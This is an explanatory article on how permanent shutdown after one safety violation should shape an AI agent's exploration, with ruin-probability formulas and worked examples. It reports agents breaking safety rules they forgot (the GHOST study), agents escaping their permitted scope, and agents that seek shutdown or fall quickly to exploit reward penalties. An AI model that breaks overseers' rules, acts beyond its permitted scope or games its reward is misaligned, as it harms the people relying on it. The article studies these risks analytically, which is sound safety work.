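# How permanent shutdown after one violation should change an AI agent's exploration

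## What changes when the first violation is also the last?

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what followed, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs and robots. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, describe practice environments for reinforcement learning as central to how the leading AI companies train their models.

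An agent that learns by exploring will make mistakes. Ordinarily it loses some reward, learns from the mistake, and carries on. But suppose an agent works under a safety rule, and the first event that breaks the rule (a violation) brings permanent shutdown, after which the agent can never act, earn reward or learn again. It still has a reason to try new things, because the methods it knows may be poor. How much should it explore, and which criterion should decide this? A designer can set a per-episode risk limit, which caps the probability of a violation within any one episode of work. But an agent may face thousands of episodes, and the limit alone does not determine its chance of getting through them all.

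### How a learning agent works

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as games of chess or delivery runs, and the task starts over when an episode ends.

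The standard objective is expected total reward, which is the sum of rewards over a run, averaged over possible runs according to their probability. If a task has no end, this sum can be infinite, so researchers discount later rewards. They multiply a reward k steps in the future by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

Permanent shutdown fits into this model easily. Textbooks already represent the end of an episode as an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves and that pays zero forever. Shutdown is that same state without the fresh start. Take an action that earns r if it goes well and causes a violation with probability q. Let V be the reward that the agent can still expect if it survives, its continuation value. If a violation pays nothing, the action is worth

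(1 − q)(r + γV).

The agent risks losing V as well as r, so the same q lowers expected reward more for an agent with a long future. With V at 1,000 and no discounting, each percentage point of q lowers expected reward by slightly more than 10 units.

Discounting is a sort of shutdown risk. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) model it in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* by giving every step a probability 1 − γ of moving to an absorbing end state, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the agent plans as though its run had a 1% chance of ending at each step, regardless of its actions. The risk of shutdown for a violation, by contrast, depends on what the agent does.

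The formula needs q and V, and an agent that is still learning knows neither. It has to explore to find them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that don't look ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. Common exploration rules are crude. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks a random action. R-max treats an unfamiliar action as though it gave the highest possible reward, until the agent has tried it enough. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither rule includes any way to avoid danger. This hardly matters in an Atari game, where the worst outcome is a lower score or some damage. In the real world, a badly chosen action can destroy the agent or leave it in a state it can't get out of.

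### Why most theory lets the agent recover

Trying everything works if no single trial can spoil the rest of the run. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, find some version of the assumption that none can in nearly all the theory of sequential decisions. In bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, bounding the rewards is enough to guarantee this. One bad choice then reduces the total reward by a limited amount, and its effect on the average vanishes over a long run. Standard bandit algorithms therefore begin by trying every option at least once.

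Bounding each reward doesn't keep the loss from permanent shutdown small, because the agent forfeits every later reward. If each of 1,000 episodes gives a reward of 1, an agent that commits a violation in the first episode loses 1,000. Doubling the number of episodes doubles the loss, so it remains the same share of the total reward however long the run is.

Where actions change the state, theorists need a further assumption, such as a reset that returns the environment to its starting state after each episode. Resets are easy in simulation. Scale AI, which sells practice environments for AI agents, advertises that customers can reset and inspect them between runs. Theorists who do without resets usually assume that the decision process is ergodic, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel put this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually",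 but they think the assumption rarely holds in practice. Most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much, and a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own from a crash. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) complain that much of the field "assumes away the problem" in this way. They prove that, under one condition on the environment, sufficiently thorough explorers end up destroyed or incapacitated.

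Some researchers also make this assumption, less visibly, in how they measure regret, the gap between the reward the agent collects and the reward a reference policy would have collected. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that some researchers compute regret only from the agent's current position onward. The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows the flaw. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. An agent that lands in Hell has zero regret from then on, because every action available there is equally bad. An agent in permanent shutdown would also have zero regret by this measure.

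"Ergodic" also has a second meaning. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call a reward process ergodic if one long run has the same average as many parallel runs. They give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. Across many robots making their first trip, the direct route averages about 89 points and the detour 80. But a single robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, so its average over an endless run is zero. With these figures, the direct route has the higher expected total for up to 22 trips, and the detour has it from 23 trips on.

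*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measured how learning agents perform without resets. Its simulated robot tasks have a parameter, ρ, from 0 to 1, that sets how easily a mistake becomes irreversible. Raising ρ doesn't make a task harder for an agent that makes no mistakes. In one task, a robot arm repositions objects on a table, and a higher ρ moves the goals closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of runs that ended with an object irretrievably off the table rose from 0.10 to 0.95 as ρ increased. Agents with resets kept learning steadily, and none of their runs ended that way.

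Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended stuck. This is partly true by definition, because a fallen object no longer counts as lost when the shelf is there. The comparison still shows that the same rate of mistakes can be harmless in one setting and final in another. In a separate navigation task, one agent that planned with a learned model of its world eventually found a fast path across the hazard, but it fell into the trap while exploring. An agent with only one life would have to survive that exploration before it could use such a path.

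Planning ahead does not solve the problem if the planner considers only average outcomes. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) includes a theorem about planners whose model predicts only the mean outcome of each action. It compares two environments with identical mean predictions. In both, a crossing reaches the goal in T steps, but in one of them the crossing leads with probability p to a state with no way out. Since its predictions don't distinguish the two environments, the planner makes the same choice either way, and that choice must be wrong in at least one of them. Over episodes of L steps, its losses in the two environments add up to at least p(L − T)/2 steps, rounded down. For L = 100, T = 20 and p = 0.5, that is 20 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel gave a similar example of a policy that is safe in the average of two equally likely worlds but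 unsafe for an agent that must be in one or the other.

### What the agent loses, and how it can lose it

Permanent shutdown takes away the agent's continuation value, which the formula above quantifies, and its chance to learn from the violation. In ordinary trial and error, a robot that drops a cup can grip the next one differently. A violation that ends the run may be the best evidence the agent ever gets about a danger, but the agent has no decisions left in which to use it. The agent's own experience can therefore teach it about q only through trials that it survived.

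The agent's losses may differ from those of the people it works for. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial agent that just stops when the company goes bankrupt, while the human behind it may still be liable for the debts.

An agent can also fail gradually. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies an agent that starts with a budget B. In each round it picks an option, and a reward between −1 and 1 raises or lowers the budget. The run ends in the first round that leaves the budget at zero or below. This describes an investor who runs out of money, or a medical trial that stops once patients' results fall below a threshold that an ethics committee chose in advance. Early exploration is dangerous here too, because a few bad choices at the start can end the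 run. Riou and colleagues conclude that a successful policy has to favour options that look good from the early rounds, when an ordinary bandit algorithm would still be sampling freely.

An agent with a reserve can watch its balance fall and change course, and it learns from every loss short of the last. If an option loses one unit one time in ten and gains one unit otherwise, a reserve of one unit has a 10% chance of running out in the first round. A reserve of five units has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running out in the first five rounds. When a single violation ends the run, the agent has no reserve to absorb the loss and cannot build one. An agent that has earned 900 is as exposed as one that has earned nothing, so advice designed for reserves may not carry over.

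How often the agent has to bear a risk also matters. Crossing an unfamiliar bridge is a one-off risk, because the first crossing shows whether the bridge can hold the robot. If it can, later crossings are safe. The crowd on the delivery robot's direct route is a standing risk, because the robot faces it on every trip and surviving earlier trips doesn't make the next one safer.

### One case in two versions

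Suppose an agent has a lifetime of 1,000 episodes and knows a risk-free method that earns 1 per episode, so it can always finish with 1,000. Rewards add up without discounting. If the agent commits a violation, it earns nothing for that episode and gets no further episodes, but it keeps the reward it has already earned.

In version A, the agent may try a new method once, and the trial causes a violation with probability p. If there is no violation, the agent earns the usual 1 for that episode and has a 0.2 probability of discovering a method that earns 1.5 and is safe from then on. If it doesn't discover one, it returns permanently to the known method. Since the trial never earns more than an ordinary episode, its only benefit is the chance of finding the better method.

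In version B, the agent already knows that a new method earns 1.5, and every use of it carries the same 0.1% chance of a violation. The agent can switch between this method and the known one in any episode. Strictly speaking, this is no longer exploration, since using the new method teaches the agent nothing, but exploration can lead to this situation, in which the agent has found a better method that never becomes safe.

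Both versions are simpler than any real deployment. The agent knows the probabilities, which a real agent would have to estimate. The known method carries no risk, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel remark that there is typically some very small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. Version A also leaves p open, because the largest p at which the trial is still worthwhile depends on the criterion. The 0.1% risk in version B is much smaller than most values of p worth considering, but the agent may face it a thousand times, while it faces p at most once.

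## How does a small risk per episode become near-certain shutdown?

To see what repetition does to a small risk like the one in version B, suppose that every episode carries the same probability d of a violation, whatever happened before. The agent survives N episodes only if it gets through every one of them, which has probability (1 − d)^N. Its ruin probability, the probability that it is ever shut down in its lifetime, is therefore

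1 − (1 − d)^N.

At a 1% risk per episode, the chance of shutdown is 63% after 100 episodes and over 99% after 500. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as a baseline for agents built on large language models, where one wrong step can spoil a long task. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at step 69.

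When d is small, the chance of shutdown depends almost entirely on the product Nd, because the chance of survival, (1 − d)^N, is close to e^(−Nd). An agent with one-tenth the risk per episode can therefore run about ten times as many episodes before it reaches the same chance of shutdown. In version B, an agent that uses the new method in all 1,000 episodes has a 63% chance of shutdown, the same as an agent that takes a 1% risk 100 times.

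The mean survival time, L, is 1/d episodes, counting the one with the violation. The agent always gets one episode, and with probability 1 − d it is then back where it started, so L = 1 + (1 − d)L, which gives L = 1/d. At 1% the mean is 100 episodes, but half of all agents have shut down by episode 69. The mean overstates how long a typical agent lasts because a minority of long-lived agents pull it up.

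A designer can also start with a cap on the ruin probability and divide it evenly across episodes. To keep the ruin probability at or below C over N episodes, d must be at most 1 − (1 − C)^(1/N), or about C/N when C is small. A 1% cap over 1,000 episodes allows a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per episode. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit would take about 300,000 independent test episodes without a violation. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI risk, includes an even split of this kind but cautions that it may not be efficient.

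### Risks that change over time

An agent's risk may fall as it learns, or rise as its work gets harder. Let d_t be the hazard in episode t, meaning the probability of a violation in that episode given survival so far. The probability of surviving N episodes is then

(1 − d_1)(1 − d_2) … (1 − d_N).

If no single episode is certain to end in a violation, the agent has a positive probability of surviving forever if and only if the hazards d_1, d_2, … have a finite sum.

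Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the survival probability is at most e^(−(d_1 + … + d_N)), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards from some episode m onward add up to less than one half. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so an agent that reaches episode m has a better than even chance of surviving forever. It reaches episode m with positive probability because only finitely many episodes come before it.

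A per-episode risk that falls towards zero may therefore still lead to near-certain shutdown. The table gives the ruin probability for four risk schedules that start at 1% per episode.

| Risk in episode t | After 100 episodes | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1%/√t | 17% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 1%/t | 5.1% | 7.2% | 9.3% | 100% |
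| 1%/t² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Under the 1/√t schedule, the risk in episode 10,000 is only 0.01%, but by then 86% of agents have shut down. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers a failure cap that shrinks at this rate, which makes failures rarer over time without limiting their total. That can be acceptable for a robot that gets another attempt after each failure.

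The 1/t schedule also makes shutdown certain eventually, but the probability of shutdown doesn't reach 50% until about 7 × 10^29 episodes. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the sum of the per-episode risks up to its last episode matters more than whether the infinite sum converges. A schedule of 50%/t² has a finite sum, but 64% of agents following it are eventually shut down, most of them in the first episode.

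Under this condition, an agent cannot explore for ever and also keep a chance of surviving for ever if every exploratory action carries a risk of at least some fixed q above zero. Suppose the agent decides at random in each episode whether to explore, with probability ε_t in episode t. To be sure of never ceasing to explore, it needs the ε_t to add up to infinity. The hazard in each episode is at least qε_t, so the hazards add up to infinity as well. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem about thorough explorers is a similar result in a much more general setting. One-off risks avoid the problem only if the agent eventually runs out of new things to try, or if the risks of trying them shrink fast enough. Version A has a single trial, so the sum and the ruin probability are both p.

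### When episodes are not independent

The product formula is exact for any agent, because each d_t already takes survival into account. A designer usually has a different number, such as the share of fresh agents that commit a violation in a one-episode test. Compounding that number assumes that agents that survive one episode are as likely to commit a violation in the next as fresh agents are.

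Suppose 2% of a batch of robots have a hidden fault that causes a violation in half of all episodes, while the other 98% never commit one. A one-episode test of the batch gives a violation rate of 1%. From that rate, the compounding formula would give a ruin probability of 63% after 100 episodes, but the actual probability is 2% because only the faulty robots ever fail. They usually fail within the first few episodes, so a robot that has survived five has only about a 0.06% chance of being faulty.

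*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that, for a fixed average success rate, hidden variation shared by all of an agent's trials makes it more likely that every trial succeeds than if the trials were independent. Other kinds of dependence can make it less likely. For example, if exactly one of 100 episodes, chosen at random, contains a fatal trap, each episode taken alone has a 1% risk, but no agent gets through all 100.

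*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) bounds the probability that at least one of N agents acts outside its permitted scope, when each has probability F of doing so. If nothing is known about how the agents' failures are related, that probability lies between F and NF (or 1, if NF exceeds 1). The same bounds apply to N episodes of one agent. An agent with a 1% risk in one-episode tests could therefore have anywhere from a 1% to a 100% chance of shutdown over 100 episodes.

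This is a good reason to set the per-episode limit at C/N. The sum of the risks is an upper bound on the ruin probability, so the limit holds even if the episodes are not independent. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound to turn short-term guarantees for a driving system into a long-term guarantee that the total violation probability grows at most linearly with time. However, the limit may be far too strict if most of the risk comes from a shared fault.

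The available data on how dependent real agents' failures are mostly concern failed tasks, which are not the same as violations. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard rate fitted results from the research organisation METR reasonably well. On that model, an agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's probability of success. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton found falling hazard rates for every AI model tested.

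A falling hazard need not mean that an agent gets more reliable as it works. In the robot example, the batch's hazard falls because the faulty robots drop out, though no individual robot improves. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs are more informative. Zhao cites a finding that when METR ran one agent on one task repeatedly, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So some of the risk seems to depend on the pairing of agent and task, as it depends on the individual robot in the robot example.

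Other results suggest that errors can make further errors more likely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared agents' success on short and long tasks. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If the risks were independent, it would have succeeded on about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%. Wang and colleagues also report an experiment by other researchers in which a model's accuracy fell after wrong outputs were inserted into its history.

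An agent that notices and repairs its errors can lower the hazard again. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of final failure. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The rates are made up, and recovery only delays failure in this model, with survival falling to about 10% after 500 steps. A violation that triggers shutdown corresponds to the failed state, so the agent has to recover before it breaks the rule.

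### Tasks that finish early

An agent that finishes its task, or gives up safely, stops running the risks of that task. In Bouke's model, each attempt ends in completion, a safe stop, an escape (an action with effects outside the permitted scope) or another attempt. Let e be the probability of an escape on each attempt and h the probability that the run ends on that attempt in any of the three ways. The probability of an escape within K attempts is then

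(e/h)(1 − (1 − h)^K).

With e at 1% and h at 10%, the total probability of an escape never exceeds 10%, however many attempts the agent makes. A designer who tolerates a 5% risk can allow six attempts. The ability to give up matters a great deal in this model, because if a task is impossible and the agent never stops on its own, e equals h and an escape is eventually certain. The formula assumes constant probabilities, and Bouke cautions that an agent may behave differently when it knows how many attempts remain.

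Finishing early protects the agent only if it doesn't then start another task. If each task carries a 10% chance of a violation before it ends, the probability of ruin over 20 tasks is 88%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) defines safety as a limit on the probability that an agent reaches a forbidden state before its goal, where a run stops at whichever comes first. This limits the risk per episode, so the risk still compounds for an agent that keeps receiving new goals.

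### Agents that overlook an earlier rule

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the summability argument to language-model agents that forget or ignore a safety rule from earlier in a conversation. GHOST stands for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns". No attacker is involved. For example, a user asks an agent to back up a file before deleting it, talks about other things for a while, and then asks the agent to resume the task but doesn't repeat the backup instruction.

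Their proposition concerns a series of opportunities to break the rule, numbered k = 1, 2, and so on. It assumes that after every history without a violation, the probability of a violation at opportunity k is at least ε_k. If the ε_k add up to infinity, the agent will break the rule at some point with probability 1. The opportunities need not be independent, because the lower bound holds after every safe history. If the bound is a constant ε, the probability of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

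A positive hazard at every opportunity is not enough to make shutdown near-certain. In a counterexample from Shen and colleagues, the hazards are independent and equal 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which leaves the agent about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule. They describe their result as "not a theorem that every stochastic agent must eventually violate safety".

The experiments measured only how often models broke a rule while completing a task. Shen and colleagues built 103 cases and ran each in four conditions, with a short or long history and with the rule repeated or not when the task resumed. They tested seven models, five times per condition. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, now an older model, finished the task in violation of the rule in 12.4% of runs with a long history and no reminder, and in about 1% of runs in each of the other conditions. In 11.5% of matched pairs, it completed the task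 safely with the reminder but broke the rule without it. Across the seven models, this stricter figure ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%.

Each run resumed a single task, so the paper models the build-up of risk over many opportunities rather than observing it. The paper also suggests that a longer conversation may draw the model's attention away from the rule, but says this explanation depends on assumptions that the experiments did not test.

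If GPT-5.5 had a 12.4% chance of breaking a rule on every resumed task, it would have a 93% chance of breaking at least one within 20 tasks. The measured average doesn't show that the risk is the same on every task. GPT-5.5 might fail occasionally on every kind of task, or nearly always on a few kinds and never on the rest. In the second case, an agent that does only the harmless kinds would be safe indefinitely. The proposition requires a lower bound on the risk after every safe history, which an average over 103 cases doesn't establish.

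Shen and colleagues also tested a defence that restores the forgotten rule to the agent's instructions, then uses a fixed program to check each proposed action before it takes effect. They added the check because a reminder only lowers the hazard, whereas blocking every action that breaks the rule would reduce it to zero. With this defence, GPT-5.5 committed no violations in 515 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a hazard of up to about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. A constant hazard of that size would mean a 95% chance of a violation within 500 opportunities.

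## How much will an agent that maximises expected reward explore?

An agent that maximises expected reward needs no separate rule against shutdown, because an agent that is shut down loses the reward from every later episode. How much it explores depends on how that loss compares with what it could gain by exploring.

Suppose the agent can choose a safe action, which earns r₀ and leaves it with continuation value V₀. It can also choose a risky action, which causes a violation with probability q and otherwise earns r and leaves it with continuation value V₁. Without discounting, the risky action is better if

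(1 − q)(r + V₁) > r₀ + V₀,

which rearranges to

(r + V₁) − (r₀ + V₀) > q(r + V₁).

The left side is the gain if nothing goes wrong. The right side is the probability of a violation times what a violation would destroy, which is the reward for this episode plus the continuation value. The agent should take the risk only if the left side is larger. A higher continuation value means that the gain must be larger to justify the same probability of a violation, and the continuation value changes as the number of remaining episodes falls.

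### A constant hazard works like a discount

Discounting is equivalent to a constant chance of shutdown, so a real constant chance of shutdown can be included in the discount factor. If each episode ends in shutdown with probability h whatever the agent does, a reward k episodes away has a weight of γ^k(1 − h)^k, so the discount factor is effectively multiplied by 1 − h. With γ at 0.99 and h at 1%, the combined factor is 0.9801. A reward of 1 per episode forever is then worth about 50, compared with 100 without the risk of shutdown.

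In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) derive the same equivalence in continuous time, then use a result by Sozou to extend it to an agent that doesn't know its hazard. If the agent's beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), which falls much more slowly than the e^(−kt) for a known hazard of k. With a mean hazard of 1% per step, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 9% of its value, whereas a known hazard of 1% would leave about 0.005%. This is because, as with the robots with a hidden fault, an agent that survives for long probably had a low hazard all along. So an agent that is unsure of its hazard has more reason to protect its distant future than one that knows its hazard is k.

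*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that the equivalence with a fixed discount can fail when the agent's actions affect the hazard. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) handles that case by multiplying both the reward and the discount factor by the probability that the run continues after the chosen action. This gives (1 − q)(r + γV) again, but q now depends on the state and action.

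### Version A: one trial of an unknown method

In version A, the agent may try a new method once, with probability p of a violation. Let n be the number of episodes left, including the current one. The known method would earn n. If the agent survives the trial, it earns 1 for that episode and then averages 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1 in each of the other n − 1. The trial is therefore worth

(1 − p)(1 + 1.1(n − 1)) = (1 − p)(n + 0.1(n − 1)),

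which is more than n if

p < 0.1(n − 1) / (n + 0.1(n − 1)).

With 1,000 episodes left, the limit is 99.9/1,099.9, or about 9.1%. It falls to 8.3% with ten episodes left and 4.8% with two. With one left, it is zero, because the agent would have no later episode in which to use what it found.

A longer future gives the agent more to lose from shutdown, but it also makes the discovery worth more. For large n, the gain and the loss grow almost in proportion, so the tolerable risk levels off just below 1/11.

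The agent should also run a worthwhile trial as early as possible. At p = 5%, a trial in the first episode gives an expected total of 0.95 × 1,099.9, or about 1,045. If the agent waits until 500 episodes are left, the expected total is about 1,022. Waiting reduces the reward a violation would forfeit and the reward a discovery would add at the same rate.

A 9% risk is very large by the standards of a per-episode limit, and the agent might accept it more than once. Suppose it has an endless supply of untried methods like this one and can keep testing until it finds a better one. In a very long lifetime, the 1/11 limit applies to every trial, since an agent that survives a fruitless trial is back where it started. Each trial ends in shutdown with probability p and in a discovery with probability 0.2(1 − p), so the ruin probability is

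p / (p + 0.2(1 − p)).

This is 21% for p = 5% and 33% for p = 9%. At p = 9%, the search raises expected lifetime reward by only about 0.4%. An agent that maximises expected reward will still keep exploring until it finds a better method or is shut down.

### Version B: a risk on every use

In version B, the new method earns 1.5 and every use carries a 0.1% chance of a violation. Each use gains 0.5 over the known method and puts 1.5 + V at risk, so it is worthwhile only if

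0.5 > 0.001(1.5 + V),

or V < 498.5. In the first episode V is at least 999, since the agent can always use the known method for the rest of its life. The agent should therefore start with the known method. Using the new one throughout would give an expected total of

1.5(0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999^1000) = 1,498.5(1 − 0.999^1000),

which is about 947.5, less than the safe 1,000.

Working backwards from the last episode gives the best plan. Near the end V is small, so the agent uses the new method. The last m episodes are then worth 1,498.5(1 − 0.999^m), which is 498.2 for m = 404, just below the 498.5 limit, and 499.2 for m = 405, just above it. The new method is therefore worthwhile only when at most 404 episodes remain after the current one.

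So the agent should use the known method for 595 episodes and the new one for the last 405. Its expected total is 595 + 499.2, or about 1,094, and its chance of shutdown is 1 − 0.999^405, or 33.3%. The table compares this with other plans that leave the new method until the end.

| Final episodes with the new method | Expected total reward | Chance of shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
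| 100 | 1,042.7 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1,071.8 | 18.1% |
| 300 | 1,088.6 | 25.9% |
| 405 | 1,094.2 | 33.3% |
| 600 | 1,076.4 | 45.1% |
| 1,000 | 947.5 | 63.2% |

Near the optimum, a large increase in risk adds very little reward. Going from 300 to 405 episodes raises the chance of shutdown by about 7 percentage points and the expected total reward by less than 6 units.

The order in which the agent uses the two methods matters a great deal. If it used the new method in its first 405 episodes and the known one afterwards, its chance of shutdown would still be 33.3%, but its expected total reward would be only about 896, because an earlier shutdown loses more future reward. The chance of shutdown alone is therefore not enough to distinguish these plans.

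The one-in-three chance of shutdown depends little on how dangerous the method is. When the agent switches, its chance of being shut down in the remaining episodes is roughly the extra reward divided by the new method's reward, 0.5/1.5. If each use carried a 1% risk instead of 0.1%, the agent would use the method in only its last 40 episodes, but its chance of shutdown would still be about 33%. Its expected total reward would be about 1,009, a gain of less than 1%. A longer lifetime doesn't lower the chance of shutdown either, because an agent with 10,000 episodes would still use the method for the last 405.

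The two versions differ because a longer future raises both the gain and the loss in A, but only the loss in B. The agent should therefore try one-off trials with lasting benefits early in its life and take standing risks late. Biologists reason similarly about animals. *Foraging across the life span* describes a predicted trade-off in which animals take more risks and explore more early in life, when they have time to use what they learn. *Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment*, a study of crickets, describes the hypothesis that animals expected to reproduce little in the future should invest more in the current attempt, even if this shortens their lives.

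### How discounting and the zero point change the price

Discounting future reward gives the agent less reason to avoid shutdown. With γ at 0.99, the continuation value in version B never gets above about 136, so the agent would use the new method in all 1,000 episodes and have a 63% chance of shutdown. If the agent had no fixed lifespan, it would avoid the method entirely with γ above about 0.998. Below that, it would use the method in every episode and almost surely be shut down. A designer who picks γ = 0.99 to make training easier therefore also makes the agent more willing to risk shutdown.

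An unrelated risk of shutdown has the same effect. If the agent already faces a 1% chance per episode of being shut down for reasons it can't control, it has less expected future reward to lose, so it should use the new method from the start.

How much reward an agent loses by being shut down also depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. In a task of fixed length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy collects the constant equally often. When shutdown is possible, policies that keep the agent running longer collect it more often. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.9 from the reward for each completed episode in version B and leaves the reward for shutdown at zero. The known method now earns 0.1 and the new one 0.6. The difference is still 0.5, but shutdown now loses the agent so little future reward that it should use the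 new method in all 1,000 episodes. If the designer instead adds 1 to each reward, the agent should use the new method in only the last 223 episodes, with a 20% chance of shutdown. Milosevic and colleagues show more generally that a constant added to the reward acts as an incentive to survive.

If rewards are negative, an agent gains from being shut down. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study idealised agents for which death is equivalent to an absorbing state with zero reward. They prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative. The problem also occurs in ordinary robot training. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) points out that if a simulated walker is penalised at every step and an episode ends when it falls, falling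 quickly can be a good strategy. Designers often add an "alive bonus" for each step the walker stays upright.

### Caution and gambling near a catastrophe

In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) examines how continuation value affects an agent whose distance from disaster can change. The agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it maximises expected reward regardless of variation. Its state is a number S, and if S falls to zero, the agent enters a catastrophic state it can never leave. A safe action changes S by a fixed amount. A risky action raises S by one amount with probability p and otherwise lowers it by another. The reward is the change in S, with later rewards discounted by a factor β. Chen solved the model for 495 parameter configurations.

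In growth configurations, both actions raise S on average, and the risky one raises it more. In Chen's main example, the safe action adds 1, while the risky one adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. An agent that looked only one step ahead would always choose the risky action. The optimal agent takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, where a single loss would cause it, and the risky action in states further away.

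In decline configurations, both actions lower S on average, and the risky one lowers it more. In one example, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average of −18. The optimal agent takes the safe action in some states but the risky one in the 16 states nearest the catastrophe. In those 16 states, the safe action causes the catastrophe immediately, while the risky one has a 40% chance of postponing it. The agent took the risky action in the nearest states in all 69 decline configurations.

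These two patterns resemble what psychologists call prospect theory, which describes people as cautious about gains, inclined to gamble over losses, and about twice as sensitive to losses as to gains. Chen measures the agent's loss sensitivity as the fall in continuation value after a loss divided by the rise after a win. Far from the catastrophe, in growth, this ratio approaches

(z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z),

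where r is the size of a loss relative to a win, and z is the number between 0 and 1 that solves β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1.

When wins and losses are the same size, r = 1 and the ratio simplifies to 1/z. With p = 0.65 and β = 0.95, the equation becomes 0.65z + 0.35/z = 1/0.95, which gives z ≈ 0.467 and a loss sensitivity of about 2.14. A loss therefore lowers the continuation value by more than twice as much as an equal win raises it, even though the agent values every unit of reward equally.

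The ratio does not measure caution, because far from the catastrophe both the fall and the rise are tiny and the agent always chooses the risky action. Chen also stresses that the ratio is not an estimate of how people feel about losses. The more useful finding for exploration is that an agent with the same objective can be cautious or gamble, depending on whether safe play leads away from the catastrophe.

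A similar effect appears under a different objective. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an investor who maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth and must stop, at a loss, if wealth falls to a threshold. In this continuous-time model, the best fixed stake is always smaller than it would be without the threshold, provided wealth could fall to the threshold before the investment period ends. An observer unaware of the threshold would conclude that the investor simply disliked risk.

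Chen's agent can avoid risks until it has built up some distance, and then start taking them. The agent in version B can't build up distance, so it waits to take risks until it has less future reward to lose.

Chen's agents know the probabilities in advance. In another test, a simple learning algorithm that didn't know them reached nearly the same values, with a correlation of 0.98 in growth and 1.00 in decline. However, it trained for 500,000 episodes and restarted from a random state each time it entered the catastrophe. Permanent shutdown rules out such restarts.

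### Is a one-in-three chance of shutdown a mistake?

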